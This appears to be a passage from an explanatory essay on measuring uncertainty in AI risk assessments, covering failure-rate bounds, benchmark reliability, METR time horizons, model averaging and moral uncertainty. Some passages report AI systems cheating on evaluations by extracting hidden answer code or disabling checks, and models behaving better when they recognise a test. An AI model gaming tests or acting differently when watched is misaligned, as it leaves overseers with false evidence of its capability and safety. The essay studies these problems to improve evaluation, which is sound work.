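upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

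The clean record doesn't rule out a deletion rate of 1%, which would mean 10,000 deletions a day if customers use the system a million times a day. To support a claim that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000, the developer needs about 300,000 clean runs, or about 474,000 runs in total if one fails. Rabanser and colleagues cite an industrial standard, SIL 4, which requires a probability of dangerous failure below 1 in 100,000, and a US aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

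These bounds also assume the runs are independent. If the 300 runs are ten attempts at each of 30 tasks, and the system does the same thing every time it sees a task, the developer has only 30 independent observations and a bound of 9.5%. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) guards against a similar error in its analysis of safety benchmarks by giving each prompt its own random effect, much like the question difficulties above.

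A Bayesian who starts by treating every value of p as equally likely gets almost the same bound from 300 clean runs, and an average estimate of 0.33%. Someone with good reasons to expect a lower rate could report a lower figure, but it would depend far more on those reasons than on the test.

Testing two layers of protection can support a low rate with fewer tests. Suppose the developer adds a monitor that blocks deletions and plants 300 deletions to test it, and the monitor catches all of them. If the system attempts a deletion in at most 1% of runs and the monitor misses at most 1% of attempts, a deletion gets through in at most 1 in 10,000 runs. The developer can claim this with at least 90% confidence after 600 tests instead of 30,000. But this works only if the monitor is as good at catching real deletions as planted ones. Mistakes that the system makes in unusual situations may be exactly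 the ones that the monitor doesn't recognise.

The developer could also hire people to try to provoke a deletion. They may find one much sooner than random runs would, and a single deletion would refute a claim that the system never deletes data. If they find none, though, the 3/n rule doesn't apply, because their attempts are not a random sample of ordinary use.

### What more runs cannot fix

All these intervals assume that the test resembles the use the developer cares about. In *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, nine countries and the European Union advise evaluators to define what they want to measure and then justify their choice of tasks. A test has *construct validity* if it measures the intended ability, and *external validity* if its results carry over to real conditions.

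If the developer's mock company network leaves out defenders and much of what criminals have to do, a million runs could give a very precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Even ranking tasks by difficulty is risky. On GPQA-Diamond, NIST found only a weak relationship between the difficulty question writers assigned and the difficulty for the 22 models. Either different questions are hard for people and for models, or the writers' labels were poor.

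A human uplift study compares moderately skilled people who have the AI system with others who have only ordinary tools such as internet search. Suppose 15 of 50 people succeed with the system and 10 of 50 without it. The estimated uplift is 10 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −7 to 27. That interval is much wider than the one around the benchmark score, but uplift is closer to what the developer needs to know. Field tests come closer still. According to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, NIST's ARIA programme combines model testing with adversarial testing and trials in realistic scenarios with human users, partly to find effects that nobody anticipated.

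**Weak elicitation.** Elicitation means adjusting prompts, tools and settings to bring out what a system can do. Much depends on the *scaffold*, the software that gives a model its tools and turns its output into actions. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured this with 30,859 runs from 22 agent benchmarks. They calculated how reliably a benchmark ranks models, on a scale from 0 to 1:

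reliability = M / (M + T/t + S/s + E/(t × s))

M is the variance due to lasting differences between models. T is the variance that arises because some models do better on some tasks, S is the variance that arises because some models do better with some scaffolds, and E is the remaining variance. The benchmark has t tasks and s scaffolds. As the number of tasks grows, T/t and E/(t × s) approach zero, but S/s doesn't change. If S equals M and the evaluator has tried two scaffolds, reliability cannot exceed 0.67, however many tasks the benchmark has.

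The benchmarks reliably ranked complete systems (a particular model with a particular scaffold), with reliability scores from 0.935 to 0.994. For the underlying models, the scores ranged from 0.148 to 0.841. Adding infinitely many similar tasks would have raised these by at most 0.097. Keeping the number of tasks fixed but spreading them over nine different benchmarks was projected to raise reliability from 0.44 to 0.75.

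Hardy and colleagues studied rankings, while our developer needs to know how dangerous one model is. The lesson about scaffolds probably still applies, but the developer should report the best result it could get instead of averaging over scaffolds as they do, because criminals will choose whichever scaffold works best. It should also report how many scaffolds it tried and how much effort it spent.

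Searching for the best setup can also inflate the score. If the developer tried 20 prompts that all gave the system the success rates described earlier, the best of them would score about 44 instead of 40 by chance alone. The International Network therefore recommends choosing the setup on one set of tasks, typically 70–80% of the total, and reporting results only from the rest. If the developer holds back 25 of its 100 tasks for reporting, the margin for generalized accuracy grows from about ±10 to ±19 points. A developer with few tasks has to write more or choose between finding the best setup and measuring the score precisely.

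A model may have seen the test questions during training, which is called contamination. Comparing its scores on public questions and on new ones of similar difficulty gives an estimate of the effect, and keeping the questions secret helps prevent it. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that in July 2026 NIST launched an evaluation programme that uses data inaccessible to developers. Contamination in a test of hacking skill makes a system look more dangerous than it is. It is worse for safety in a test of good behaviour, because it makes the system look safer than it is.

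Models can also cheat by looking up answers or disabling the checks on their work, so evaluators have to read transcripts as well as scores. Wrong answer keys also distort scores. Earlier researchers found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. With the faulty tasks removed, accuracy rose and the agents' confidence matched their results better, because an agent that is confidently right looks overconfident when the key is wrong.

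**Models that recognise a test.** Suppose a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of them. Then only about 30 of the developer's 300 clean runs are evidence about ordinary use, and the upper bound on the deletion rate is about 10% instead of 1%. If the model recognises every test, the runs provide no bound.

Researchers have observed such *evaluation awareness* in both open and proprietary models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned that it was being tested. The share of transcripts with such remarks is the easiest metric to collect, but the International Network warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. A better design compares behaviour on the same task with and without signs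 of a test. Researchers can also intervene on the model's internal activity. Hua and colleagues (2025), cited in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, reported that this could reduce test-aware behaviour and make outputs more like those in deployment. A change in behaviour after such an intervention shows that awareness affects behaviour, but not how much awareness remains.

### Whether chance and ignorance can be separated

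The argument so far has treated variation between runs as chance and untried scaffolds as lack of knowledge. Some researchers think this distinction is confused, and variation between runs illustrates why. Rabanser and colleagues turned off the deliberate randomness in how models choose words, where the models allowed it, and the results still varied. They attribute this to causes such as rounding in computer arithmetic and the load on the provider's servers. An engineer who controls the servers could remove some of that variation, but a criminal using the public service could not. The same variation could therefore count as lack of knowledge for the engineer and as chance for the criminal.

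Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, show that researchers also use conflicting definitions of epistemic uncertainty. In their example, a learner has narrowed the possibilities to two: an event is either certain or impossible. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it means disagreement between the remaining possibilities, but close to zero if it means how many possibilities remain. A third definition uses the distance from previously seen data, so the answer depends on what the learner has seen.

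Aleatoric uncertainty has a similar problem, because researchers disagree about how to classify approximation error, such as the gap between a straight line and a curved relationship. Some call this error aleatoric because no amount of data will remove it from a straight-line model, while others call it epistemic because a curved model would remove it. The ransomware analysts' disagreement about new gangs could likewise be classified as either.

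The usual formulas also fail to separate aleatoric uncertainty (chance) from epistemic uncertainty (ignorance) in practice. According to *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, Mucsányi and colleagues tested twelve methods that estimate both, and the rank correlation between the two estimates was between 0.8 and 0.999. The aleatoric estimates detected unfamiliar inputs about as well as the epistemic estimates did, although unfamiliarity is supposed to be a matter of knowledge. In 2009, the engineers Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen concluded that the labels only express which uncertainties a modeller intends to reduce.

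Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, would replace the distinction with one based on a decision. They measure uncertainty as the loss that a decision-maker expects from the best available choice:

uncertainty = min over actions a of E[loss(a, z)]

where z is the unknown fact. The reducible part is how much this is expected to fall after collecting particular data in a particular way. In the earlier release decision, if loss means what the developer could have avoided by knowing the truth, the uncertainty is 7.2, the value of perfect information. The better of the two tests there would remove 4.84 of this and the poorer one none. The same uncertainty is therefore two-thirds reducible by one test and not reducible at all by the other.

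These papers are mainly about uncertainty in the predictions of machine-learning models, and a risk analyst doesn't have to use any of the disputed formulas. Kirchhof and colleagues accept that the two terms are still useful for conveying a rough idea, if writers then define what they mean. In risk assessment, that means naming the source of each uncertainty and the study that would reduce it. Our developer could report that reruns move the score by 4 points, that a different sample of tasks could move it by 10, and that nobody has tried a second scaffold. Each of these suggests a different next step, whichever term the developer uses for it.

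Touzet and colleagues claim that most uncertainty about advanced AI is epistemic, so more knowledge could reduce it in principle. But a developer that has to decide this month can rely only on the tests it can run before then.

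## When different models give different answers

The three ransomware analysts put the added losses at $3 million, $16 million and $70 million a year, and better tests would not have settled their dispute. The range of their estimates represents the uncertainty about the harm only if the models people happened to build cover all the plausible answers and no implausible ones, and there is rarely a good reason to think they do.

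The best-documented case in AI is the *time horizon*, a measure of capability. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, published by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, defines it as the length of task, in human working time, at which a system is predicted to succeed with a given probability, usually 50%. It measures how hard a task the system can do, not how long the system can work alone, since AI systems usually finish much faster than people do.

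### How METR fits the curve

METR uses about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest take more than 20 hours. METR paid skilled people to do most of the tasks under timed conditions, and relied on estimates for the others. The AI system attempts each task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

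probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and β is the steepness of the curve. When t equals h, the probability is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. On the same curve, the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, h is about 12 hours and the 80% horizon is about 70 minutes. These values imply a β of about 0.6. On a curve this shallow, the system should solve 91% of 15-minute tasks and 40% of 24-hour tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a 95% interval for h of 5.3 to 60.6 hours. METR obtains such intervals by repeatedly resampling its own tasks and results and refitting the curve.

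### What changes when the assumptions change

In March 2026, METR found a mistake in this calculation. Its software penalised steep curves, which made every fitted curve a little too shallow. For the strongest systems, a shallower curve reaches 50% later, so the mistake lengthened their horizons. Correcting it cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. METR then tried other choices a reasonable analyst might have made.

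| Change | Effect on the 50% horizon | Effect on the 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Use a different curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models | Up to 100% higher |
| Use only the private tasks | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, mostly within 5–10% for others | Lower for most recent models |
| Count no task as longer than 8 hours | 10–15% lower for recent models | Smaller |
| Correct for errors in the human times | About 30% lower for the strongest models, possibly 0–60% | About 20% higher, possibly 0–50% |
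| Drop the shortest tasks, or the weights that limit the influence of groups of similar tasks | Less than 10% | Less than 10% |

The shape of the curve matters because AI systems sometimes fail very easy tasks. A steep logistic curve gives such failures almost no probability, so the best fit is a shallower curve that reaches 50% at a longer task length. METR showed this by changing the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes. Although this made the model's record strictly better, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled.

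The drop from using only private tasks came almost entirely from excluding a few public tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of them, and METR suspects that the drop only reflects how much a handful of tasks can affect the result.

The human times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of estimated lengths within a factor of 4. The tasks with the longest recorded times are therefore probably shorter than recorded. To correct for this, METR added more noise, measured how much the horizon rose, and extrapolated back to zero noise.

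METR concluded that most reasonable analysis choices give estimates within its published intervals, and that the choice of tasks adds more uncertainty than the choice of analysis. The intervals include the effect of drawing a different sample of tasks, which is often a factor of 2 in each direction. An earlier change to the test supports this conclusion. In January 2026, METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228, removing some and rewriting others. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, and the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the new suite had times from people who had done them.

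The trend in time horizons is less uncertain than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the human times and found that the doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in the human times as large as the differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but it would shift the horizons of old and new systems together. The choice of tasks matters more for the trend too. When METR changed its task suite, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

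### One system, three horizons

When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same tools. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Its estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored such attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
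| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave the attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | – |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. The point estimates in the other two rows fall outside the interval in the first row because that interval accounts for chance and the choice of tasks, but not for the choice of scoring rule.

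The three estimates also measure different things. Counting cheating as failure measures what the system achieved within the rules, which may understate its skill if it could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success measures how often the system passes by any means, and finding an answer key is little evidence that it could have done the work. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removes the data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. Averaging the three would be a mistake, because the result wouldn't measure anything an assessor would want to know. If the last value is taken as 270 hours, the ordinary average is 117 hours and the geometric mean is 60.

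METR could still reach a conclusion about risk without choosing between 11 hours and 270. Based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, it believed Sol was not far beyond the best existing systems at software and research tasks. It therefore judged that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research or reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. This judgement is only as reliable as the benchmark scores and trend behind it.

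Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present METR's later evaluations of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and also write in the title that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, the November update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse when a task requires judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, for instance, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

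### Why spread can be too narrow or too wide

Models that share data can share errors. METR's attempt to correct for noise in the human times shows this well. These are its results for Opus 4.6 with four different curves. (The last three uncorrected values follow from the percentage changes that METR reports.)

| Curve | Uncorrected | Corrected for noise |
|---|---|---|
| METR's standard logistic | 12.0 hours | 7.6 hours |
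| Logistic with success capped at 99.5% | 11.2 hours | 7.1 hours |
| Logistic with the same steepness for every system | 8.4 hours | 7.9 hours |
| Weibull, a curve from survival analysis | 11.2 hours | 6.8 hours |

The uncorrected estimates range from 8.4 to 12.0 hours. Treating that range as the uncertainty would have excluded all four corrected values, which are lower because all four curves had used the same noisy times. The corrected values also agree much more closely with one another, but METR remains very unsure of the correction, so the four curves can agree closely even when the horizon is very uncertain.

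The corrections people think of may also mostly shift the estimate in the same direction. METR found that most of its variations lowered recent 50% horizons. But ErnestScribbler raised horizons by 28–47% by accounting for people who tried a task and failed. Their failures suggest that the task takes longer than the successful times show. An analyst who had tried only one of these corrections could easily have mistaken the direction of the error.

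Every curve also depends on METR's choice of tasks. A main contributor to METR's original time-horizon paper reports that horizons on visual computer tasks are 40 to 100 times shorter than on software, a gap that no curve fitted to the software data could have revealed. For real research work, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October the company's agents succeeded at 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The commentator Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates from company data that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He says extrapolations from METR's benchmark give task lengths 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

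Differences in definition explain part of that gap. METR times people who are new to a task, while an expert who already knows the project might be 10 times faster. Naam also adjusts OpenAI's figure for ambiguous or impossible tasks, and he compares it with an extrapolation rather than a METR measurement of the same agents. Even so, the gap is far larger than any produced by METR's alternative curves.

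Spread can also exaggerate uncertainty, because anyone can widen it by adding a bad model. Suppose a fourth ransomware analyst expects 12,000 attacks a year and assumes that every one succeeds, which puts the extra harm at $1.18 billion. The range now runs from $3 million to $1.18 billion, although nobody has learned anything that makes the harm more uncertain. The other analysts would be right to exclude this model, since 98% of present attacks fail and nothing suggests that release would make them all succeed.

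Models are harder to rule out when they all fit past data. METR compared its curves by leaving out one group of similar tasks at a time and predicting the results for that group. The version with the same steepness for every system did best, though several others came close. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) relaxed the assumption that difficulty for AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. His estimates also predicted held-out results better. Better predictions are a good reason to prefer one curve over another within the range of tasks tested, but they can't show which is right for longer tasks.

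### Ranges, averages and decisions

An analyst with several defensible models can report the range of their answers. A range of $3 million to $70 million shows the disagreement and requires no probabilities. But it doesn't help the developer determine which side of a $25 million threshold the true value falls on, and readers may assume that value must lie within the range. An analyst who reports a range should at least state the assumption behind each end, in this case whether new gangs appear.

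*Model averaging* gives each model a weight, ideally the probability that it is right, and adds up the weighted answers. If m₁, m₂ and so on are the models' estimates, w₁, w₂ and so on are weights that sum to 1, and v₁, v₂ and so on are the variances that each model gives for its own estimate, then

average: M = Σ wᵢ × mᵢ

variance: Σ wᵢ × (vᵢ + (mᵢ − M)²)

The squared term accounts for disagreement between the models. With equal weights, the ransomware average is $29.7 million. If each analyst's estimate has a standard deviation of $5 million, the combined standard deviation is about $29 million, nearly all of it from their disagreement. Reporting the average without the combined standard deviation would make the estimate look far more certain than it is.

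The problem is that the estimate depends on the weights. Equal weights put it above the threshold, while weights of 40%, 40% and 20% give $21.6 million, which is below. Equal weights aren't neutral either, since if two analysts copied the same spreadsheet, equal weights would count it twice. Analysts can base weights on how well each model predicted past data, but past data may provide little evidence about the assumption that matters most. The METR researcher gives an example from a well-known forecasting model by the AI Futures Project. One parameter sets how much harder or easier each new doubling of the horizon will be. Changing it can move the predicted arrival of an AI that automates coding from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data on it.

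A third approach is to test whether changing the weight given to each prediction changes the decision. In the ransomware case, only the analyst who predicts new gangs puts the harm above the threshold. If the other two analysts share the remaining weight equally, the average crosses the $25 million threshold when the weight on the new-gangs prediction reaches about 26%. People who cannot agree on an exact probability may still agree that it is clearly above or below a quarter.

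The same test shows when METR's assumptions matter. Suppose a developer must add safeguards once a system's 50% horizon passes 4 hours. Every published variation for Opus 4.6 is above that, including the lowest, about 5.2 hours, which combines the noise correction with the private tasks, so the developer must add safeguards whichever curve it uses. If the limit were 10 hours, the choice of curve would determine whether the system is over it, and the developer should either treat the system as over the limit or find better evidence.

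It therefore seems best to check first whether the models lead to the same decision, and to average them only when their differences would change the decision and someone can defend the weights. But this check covers only the models considered, so if they all omit the same route to harm, they may all lead to the same wrong decision.

### The chance that the model is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how much this can matter when the estimated risk is very small. Suppose a model puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a million. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model is wrong, and if it is, the risk is 1 in 100. The total risk is

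0.999 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000011

or about 11 in a million. Ten of those 11 come from the possibility that the model is wrong. Refining the model until its own estimate is one in a billion would only lower the total to about 10 in a million. Halving the chance of an error would lower it to about 6, so a reviewer who looks for mistakes may be worth more than an analyst who improves the calculation.

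Model averaging can include an extra entry for the possibility that none of the models is right. If one model puts a risk at 1 in a million, a second model that gives the same estimate helps only if it could be right when the first is wrong. If each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in a million. But if both use the same data and that data could be faulty, the chance may still be close to 1 in 1,000.

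The developer's earlier estimate that at most 1 deletion in 10,000 runs gets past its monitor has this weakness. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the monitor can't recognise real deletions at all, so that every attempted deletion (up to 1% of runs) gets through. The rate could then be as high as 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about 11 in 10,000, and further tests with planted deletions would barely change that figure.

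A critic can fairly ask where the 1 in 1,000 and the 1 in 100 come from. The second is especially hard to defend, because a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. If the risk were still one in a million when the model is wrong, the total wouldn't change. This reasoning works best as a check on very low estimates. Anyone who reports a risk of one in a million has to believe that the chance of a serious error, multiplied by the risk if there is one, is even smaller. A 1 in 1,000 chance of error hardly matters for a risk of 8%.

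### Spread across AI systems

Differences between AI systems call for other metrics. Which summary an assessor needs depends on *who chooses the system that could do the harm*.

If ordinary customers have already chosen which models to use, the assessor needs the mean risk across models, weighted by use. Suppose five coding systems delete customers' data 2, 3, 5, 10 and 80 times per million runs, and have 40%, 30%, 20%, 8% and 2% of the market. The weighted mean is 5.1 deletions per million runs. A simple average would give 20, nearly four times too high, because it gives the worst system the same weight as the others despite its 2% market share.

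If an attacker can choose among systems, the assessor needs the worst case, which is the most dangerous system the attacker can get. The five systems in the earlier comparison solve 41 of the 100 intrusion tasks on average, but criminals with access to all five will use the one that solves 71. Releasing the system that scored 40 might therefore add little danger, though it would add more if the strongest system were expensive or closely monitored. Chance also tends to inflate the highest of several systems' scores, much as it inflates the score from the best of several prompts.

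An upper percentile suits a regulator who has to set one standard for many systems, including some that don't exist yet, and can accept that a few will exceed it. It is the wrong choice if a single system beyond it could cause a catastrophe. Estimating one also takes far more data than evaluators usually have. If the systems were random draws from a larger population, an evaluator would have to test 59 of them to be 95% sure that the highest score exceeds the population's 95th percentile. With six, the chance is 26%.

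In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real work tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None of them met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI capability. An employer can pick the best model for the job, so the best result is the relevant one here. For these six, reporting the mean or a percentile wouldn't change the answer, because every model fell short.

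The measured difference between two systems also includes the error in measuring each one. The 50% horizons that Metavert lists include 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 (interval 2.7–10.4), 5.9 for GPT-5.2 (3.3–13.6) and 12.0 for Claude Opus 4.6 (5.3–60.6). These intervals overlap, but the systems may still differ in capability. They attempted the same tasks, so an unusually easy set would raise all three estimates, and the METR researcher notes that comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the separate intervals suggest. He still sees little point in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best. An assessor comparing two systems should therefore calculate an interval for the difference between them, using their results on the same tasks.

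## When harms and benefits resist a common scale

The three ransomware analysts could settle their argument by waiting a year and counting the losses, but the developer couldn't learn from that count how many early fixes make up for a postponed operation. Some philosophers nevertheless think people can treat doubt about values much like doubt about facts, by giving each set of values a probability and taking an average. Whether that works depends on why the outcomes are hard to weigh against each other.

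In the easiest case, people agree on what matters but find it hard to measure. If closing a clinic matters only because of what happens to its patients, researchers can study how many get worse and by how much. AI safety benchmarks seldom grade harm by severity. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 benchmarks and finds that only 36 distinguish between levels of harm, and only 14 of those justify the levels in a principled way. The paper's own demonstration, which tests how chatbots respond to American teenagers in distress, uses four severity levels from a clinical scale, which experts converted to 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. The conversion can determine which system looks safer. Suppose one system has five failures at the 0.1 level and another has a single failure at the top level. The first scores 0.5 and the second scores 1, so the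 first looks safer. If the levels were evenly spaced, the first would score 1.67 and the second would look safer.

Deciding how many mild failures equal a severe one is partly a value judgement, so people can be unsure or disagree about it even when they know all the facts. Whittlestone and Clarke (2022), in *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics*, give the example of privacy. Most people would presumably give up some privacy to help develop life-saving treatments, but groups and cultures will disagree about how much, and there may be no clear way to decide between their views.

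Some pairs of outcomes may have no correct weighting. Philosophers call two outcomes incomparable if neither is better and they aren't equally good. A common test is to improve one of them slightly. Suppose someone can't say whether saving small firms $6 million is better or worse than keeping a clinic open for a day. If the two were exactly equal, saving the firms another $1,000 would make that the better outcome. If the person still can't say which is better, then either the outcomes are incomparable or the person doesn't know the answer. An outsider can hardly tell which is the case, but the difference matters because a probability can express ignorance of the right answer but can't express that no right answer exists.

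### Weights and switching values

The most common tool is a weighted score across several criteria:

score(x) = Σ wᵢ × vᵢ(x)

Here vᵢ(x) is how well option x does on criterion i, and wᵢ is the weight of that criterion. Suppose the developer can release its system to everyone (option A) or only to vetted firms (option B). The developer expects A to lead to 2 severe incidents and 10 units of benefit, and B to lead to 1 incident and 4 units. Each incident closes a clinic for a day, and each unit of benefit is $1 million that firms save by fixing flaws early.

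Analysts often rescale each criterion so that the worst option gets 0 and the best gets 1. Option A then scores 1 for benefit and 0 for incidents, B scores the reverse, and with equal weights they tie at 0.5. Even equal weights imply a trade-off, in this case that one incident is as bad as losing 6 units of benefit. If the developer adds the option of withholding the system, with no incidents and no benefit, both ranges widen, and equal weights now imply that an incident is as bad as losing 5 units. The implied trade-off has changed even though nobody's values have, so weights on rescaled criteria mean little unless the analyst also reports the ranges.

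An assessor can avoid choosing a weight by reporting a *switching value*, the weight at which the decision changes. If each incident counts as a loss of w units, A is worth 10 − 2w and B is worth 4 − w. They are equal when

w = (10 − 4) / (2 − 1) = 6

Option A is better only if an incident counts for less than 6 units. The assessor can report this threshold and leave the weight to whoever has the authority to set it. Two people who weight an incident at 1 and 4 units don't need to agree on the weight, since both prefer A.

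Uncertainty about the facts makes the switching value uncertain too. If A might cause anywhere from 0.5 to 3 more incidents than B, the switching value lies between 2 and 12. Someone who weights an incident at 1 or at 20 can still decide immediately. For someone who weights it at 5, a better forecast of incidents could be worth obtaining.

A switching value also applies only to the options compared. If the developer can withhold the system, A is best when w is below 5, withholding is best when w is above 5, and B is never best. At w = 5.5, A is worth −1, B is worth −1.5 and withholding is worth 0. An assessor who compared only A with B would correctly report a switching value of 6, but could still lead someone who uses a weight of 5.5 to choose A when withholding is better. It would be safer to report the range of weights for which each available option is best.

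This method also works for outcomes that are only partly comparable. Suppose no exact weight is correct, but any reasonable one lies between 1 and 4. Option A is best throughout that range, so the developer can choose it without picking a weight. If reasonable weights run from 1 to 10, the method rules out B but doesn't determine whether releasing to everyone is better than withholding.

### Regret over values

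Minimax regret, which earlier compared options across scenarios, can also compare them across sets of values. Hyafil and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty*, describe the method for a computer system that has to choose for a user whose preferences it knows only roughly. A utility function gives each decision a number for how good it is, and U is the set of functions that the user might have. The calculation is the same as before, with these functions in place of scenarios:

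choose d to minimise: max over u in U of R(d, u)

where R(d, u) is the regret from decision d if u is the user's true utility function. If the weight on an incident could be anything from 1 to 10 units, the largest regrets occur at the two ends of the range.

| Option | Regret at w = 1 | Regret at w = 10 | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, release to everyone | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| B, release to vetted firms | 5 | 6 | **6** |
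| Withhold | 8 | 0 | 8 |

Minimax regret selects B, although B isn't the best option at any weight. A supporter would call B a fair compromise because nobody loses more than 6 by their own weighting. A critic would say the developer has chosen an option it knows is wrong. If the developer averaged over the possible weights instead, it would never choose B, so treating doubt about values as a probability can change the decision.

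Hyafil and Boutilier's user also has real preferences, so uncertainty about them is uncertainty about a fact, and the system can shrink the set U by asking more questions. The developer can likewise survey patients to learn what they prefer, but the survey won't establish how much patients' preferences should count against the firms'.

### Averaging over moral theories

William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord, in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), defend a version of the expected-value approach for doubt about ethics itself. Each moral theory gives an option a *choiceworthiness*, meaning how strong the reasons for choosing it are if that theory is right. The decision-maker multiplies this by their confidence in the theory and adds up the results:

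expected choiceworthiness of x = Σ p(Tᵢ) × CWᵢ(x)

Suppose the developer is equally confident in two theories, one that counts an incident as 1 unit and one that counts it as 10. The average weight is 5.5, so the developer should withhold the system.

The best argument for averaging the weights by confidence is that stakes should matter as well as confidence. People avoid a small chance of killing someone even when they think the act is probably harmless, and it seems odd to ignore a small chance that an act is seriously wrong. But large stakes can also dominate the average. If the developer is 99% confident in a weight of 1 and gives a 1% chance to a weight of 1,000, the average is about 11, and the theory that the developer almost completely rejects determines the decision.

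The averaging also assumes that a unit means the same thing in both theories, and nothing guarantees this. Under the second theory, an incident matters ten times as much as a unit of savings. That could be because incidents matter ten times as much as they do under the first theory, or because savings matter only a tenth as much. On the second reading, the second theory's values for A, B and withholding are −1, −0.6 and 0 instead of −10, −6 and 0. The average for A rises from −1 to 3.5, and the developer should release the system to everyone. The second theory ranks the options the same way on both readings, which differ only in how they compare it with the first. Minimax regret has the same problem, because rescaling the second theory would make A the choice under that rule too.

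When theories measure differences between options but share no unit, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord propose rescaling their values so that every theory has the same variance. In the example, this leaves full release and withholding almost exactly tied. The rule prevents a theory from gaining influence by using bigger numbers, but it in effect assumes that every theory has the same amount at stake. The result also depends on which options the analyst includes in the variance calculation.

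Uncertainty about values is only partly like uncertainty about facts. Analysts who disagree about how much a cyberattack would cost can average their estimates, because $1 million is the same loss in every model. Theories that disagree about what matters may have no shared unit, and choosing a unit for them is itself a value judgement.

### How much extinction risk growth could justify

The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, shows how much can depend on a single judgement of this kind. He asks how large a risk of human extinction a society should accept in return for faster economic growth from AI. In his simpler model, running the AI for another year raises consumption by a rate g, here 10%, and brings a probability δ of ending humanity. A year of life is worth

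v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c)

years of consumption, where u(c) is the utility of consuming c and u′(c) is the utility of a little more. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and consumption is about $40,000 per person, so v is about 6. It rises as people get richer. Society should keep running the AI until v reaches g/δ, because after that the expected loss of life outweighs the extra growth.

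How quickly v rises depends on the curvature of the utility function, written γ:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1 − γ), or ū + log c if γ = 1

The constant ū makes life better than death, which has a utility of zero. Doubling consumption always adds the same amount of utility if γ is 1, but if γ is 2, it halves the gap between utility and its upper limit.

Jones uses two values of δ, 1% and 2% a year, and describes both as "completely made up". If δ is 1%, society should stop running the AI when v reaches 10. With γ = 1, this takes 40 years, during which consumption grows 55-fold and humanity faces a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ = 2, society should stop after 4.5 years, with consumption up 57% and a total risk of 4%. With γ = 3, it should accept a total risk of only 2%. If δ is 2%, g/δ is 5, which is below v's starting value of 6, so society shouldn't run the AI at all.

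His second model does not require choosing δ. It treats extinction as a one-time risk and calculates the largest risk worth taking, given the benefits AI would bring.

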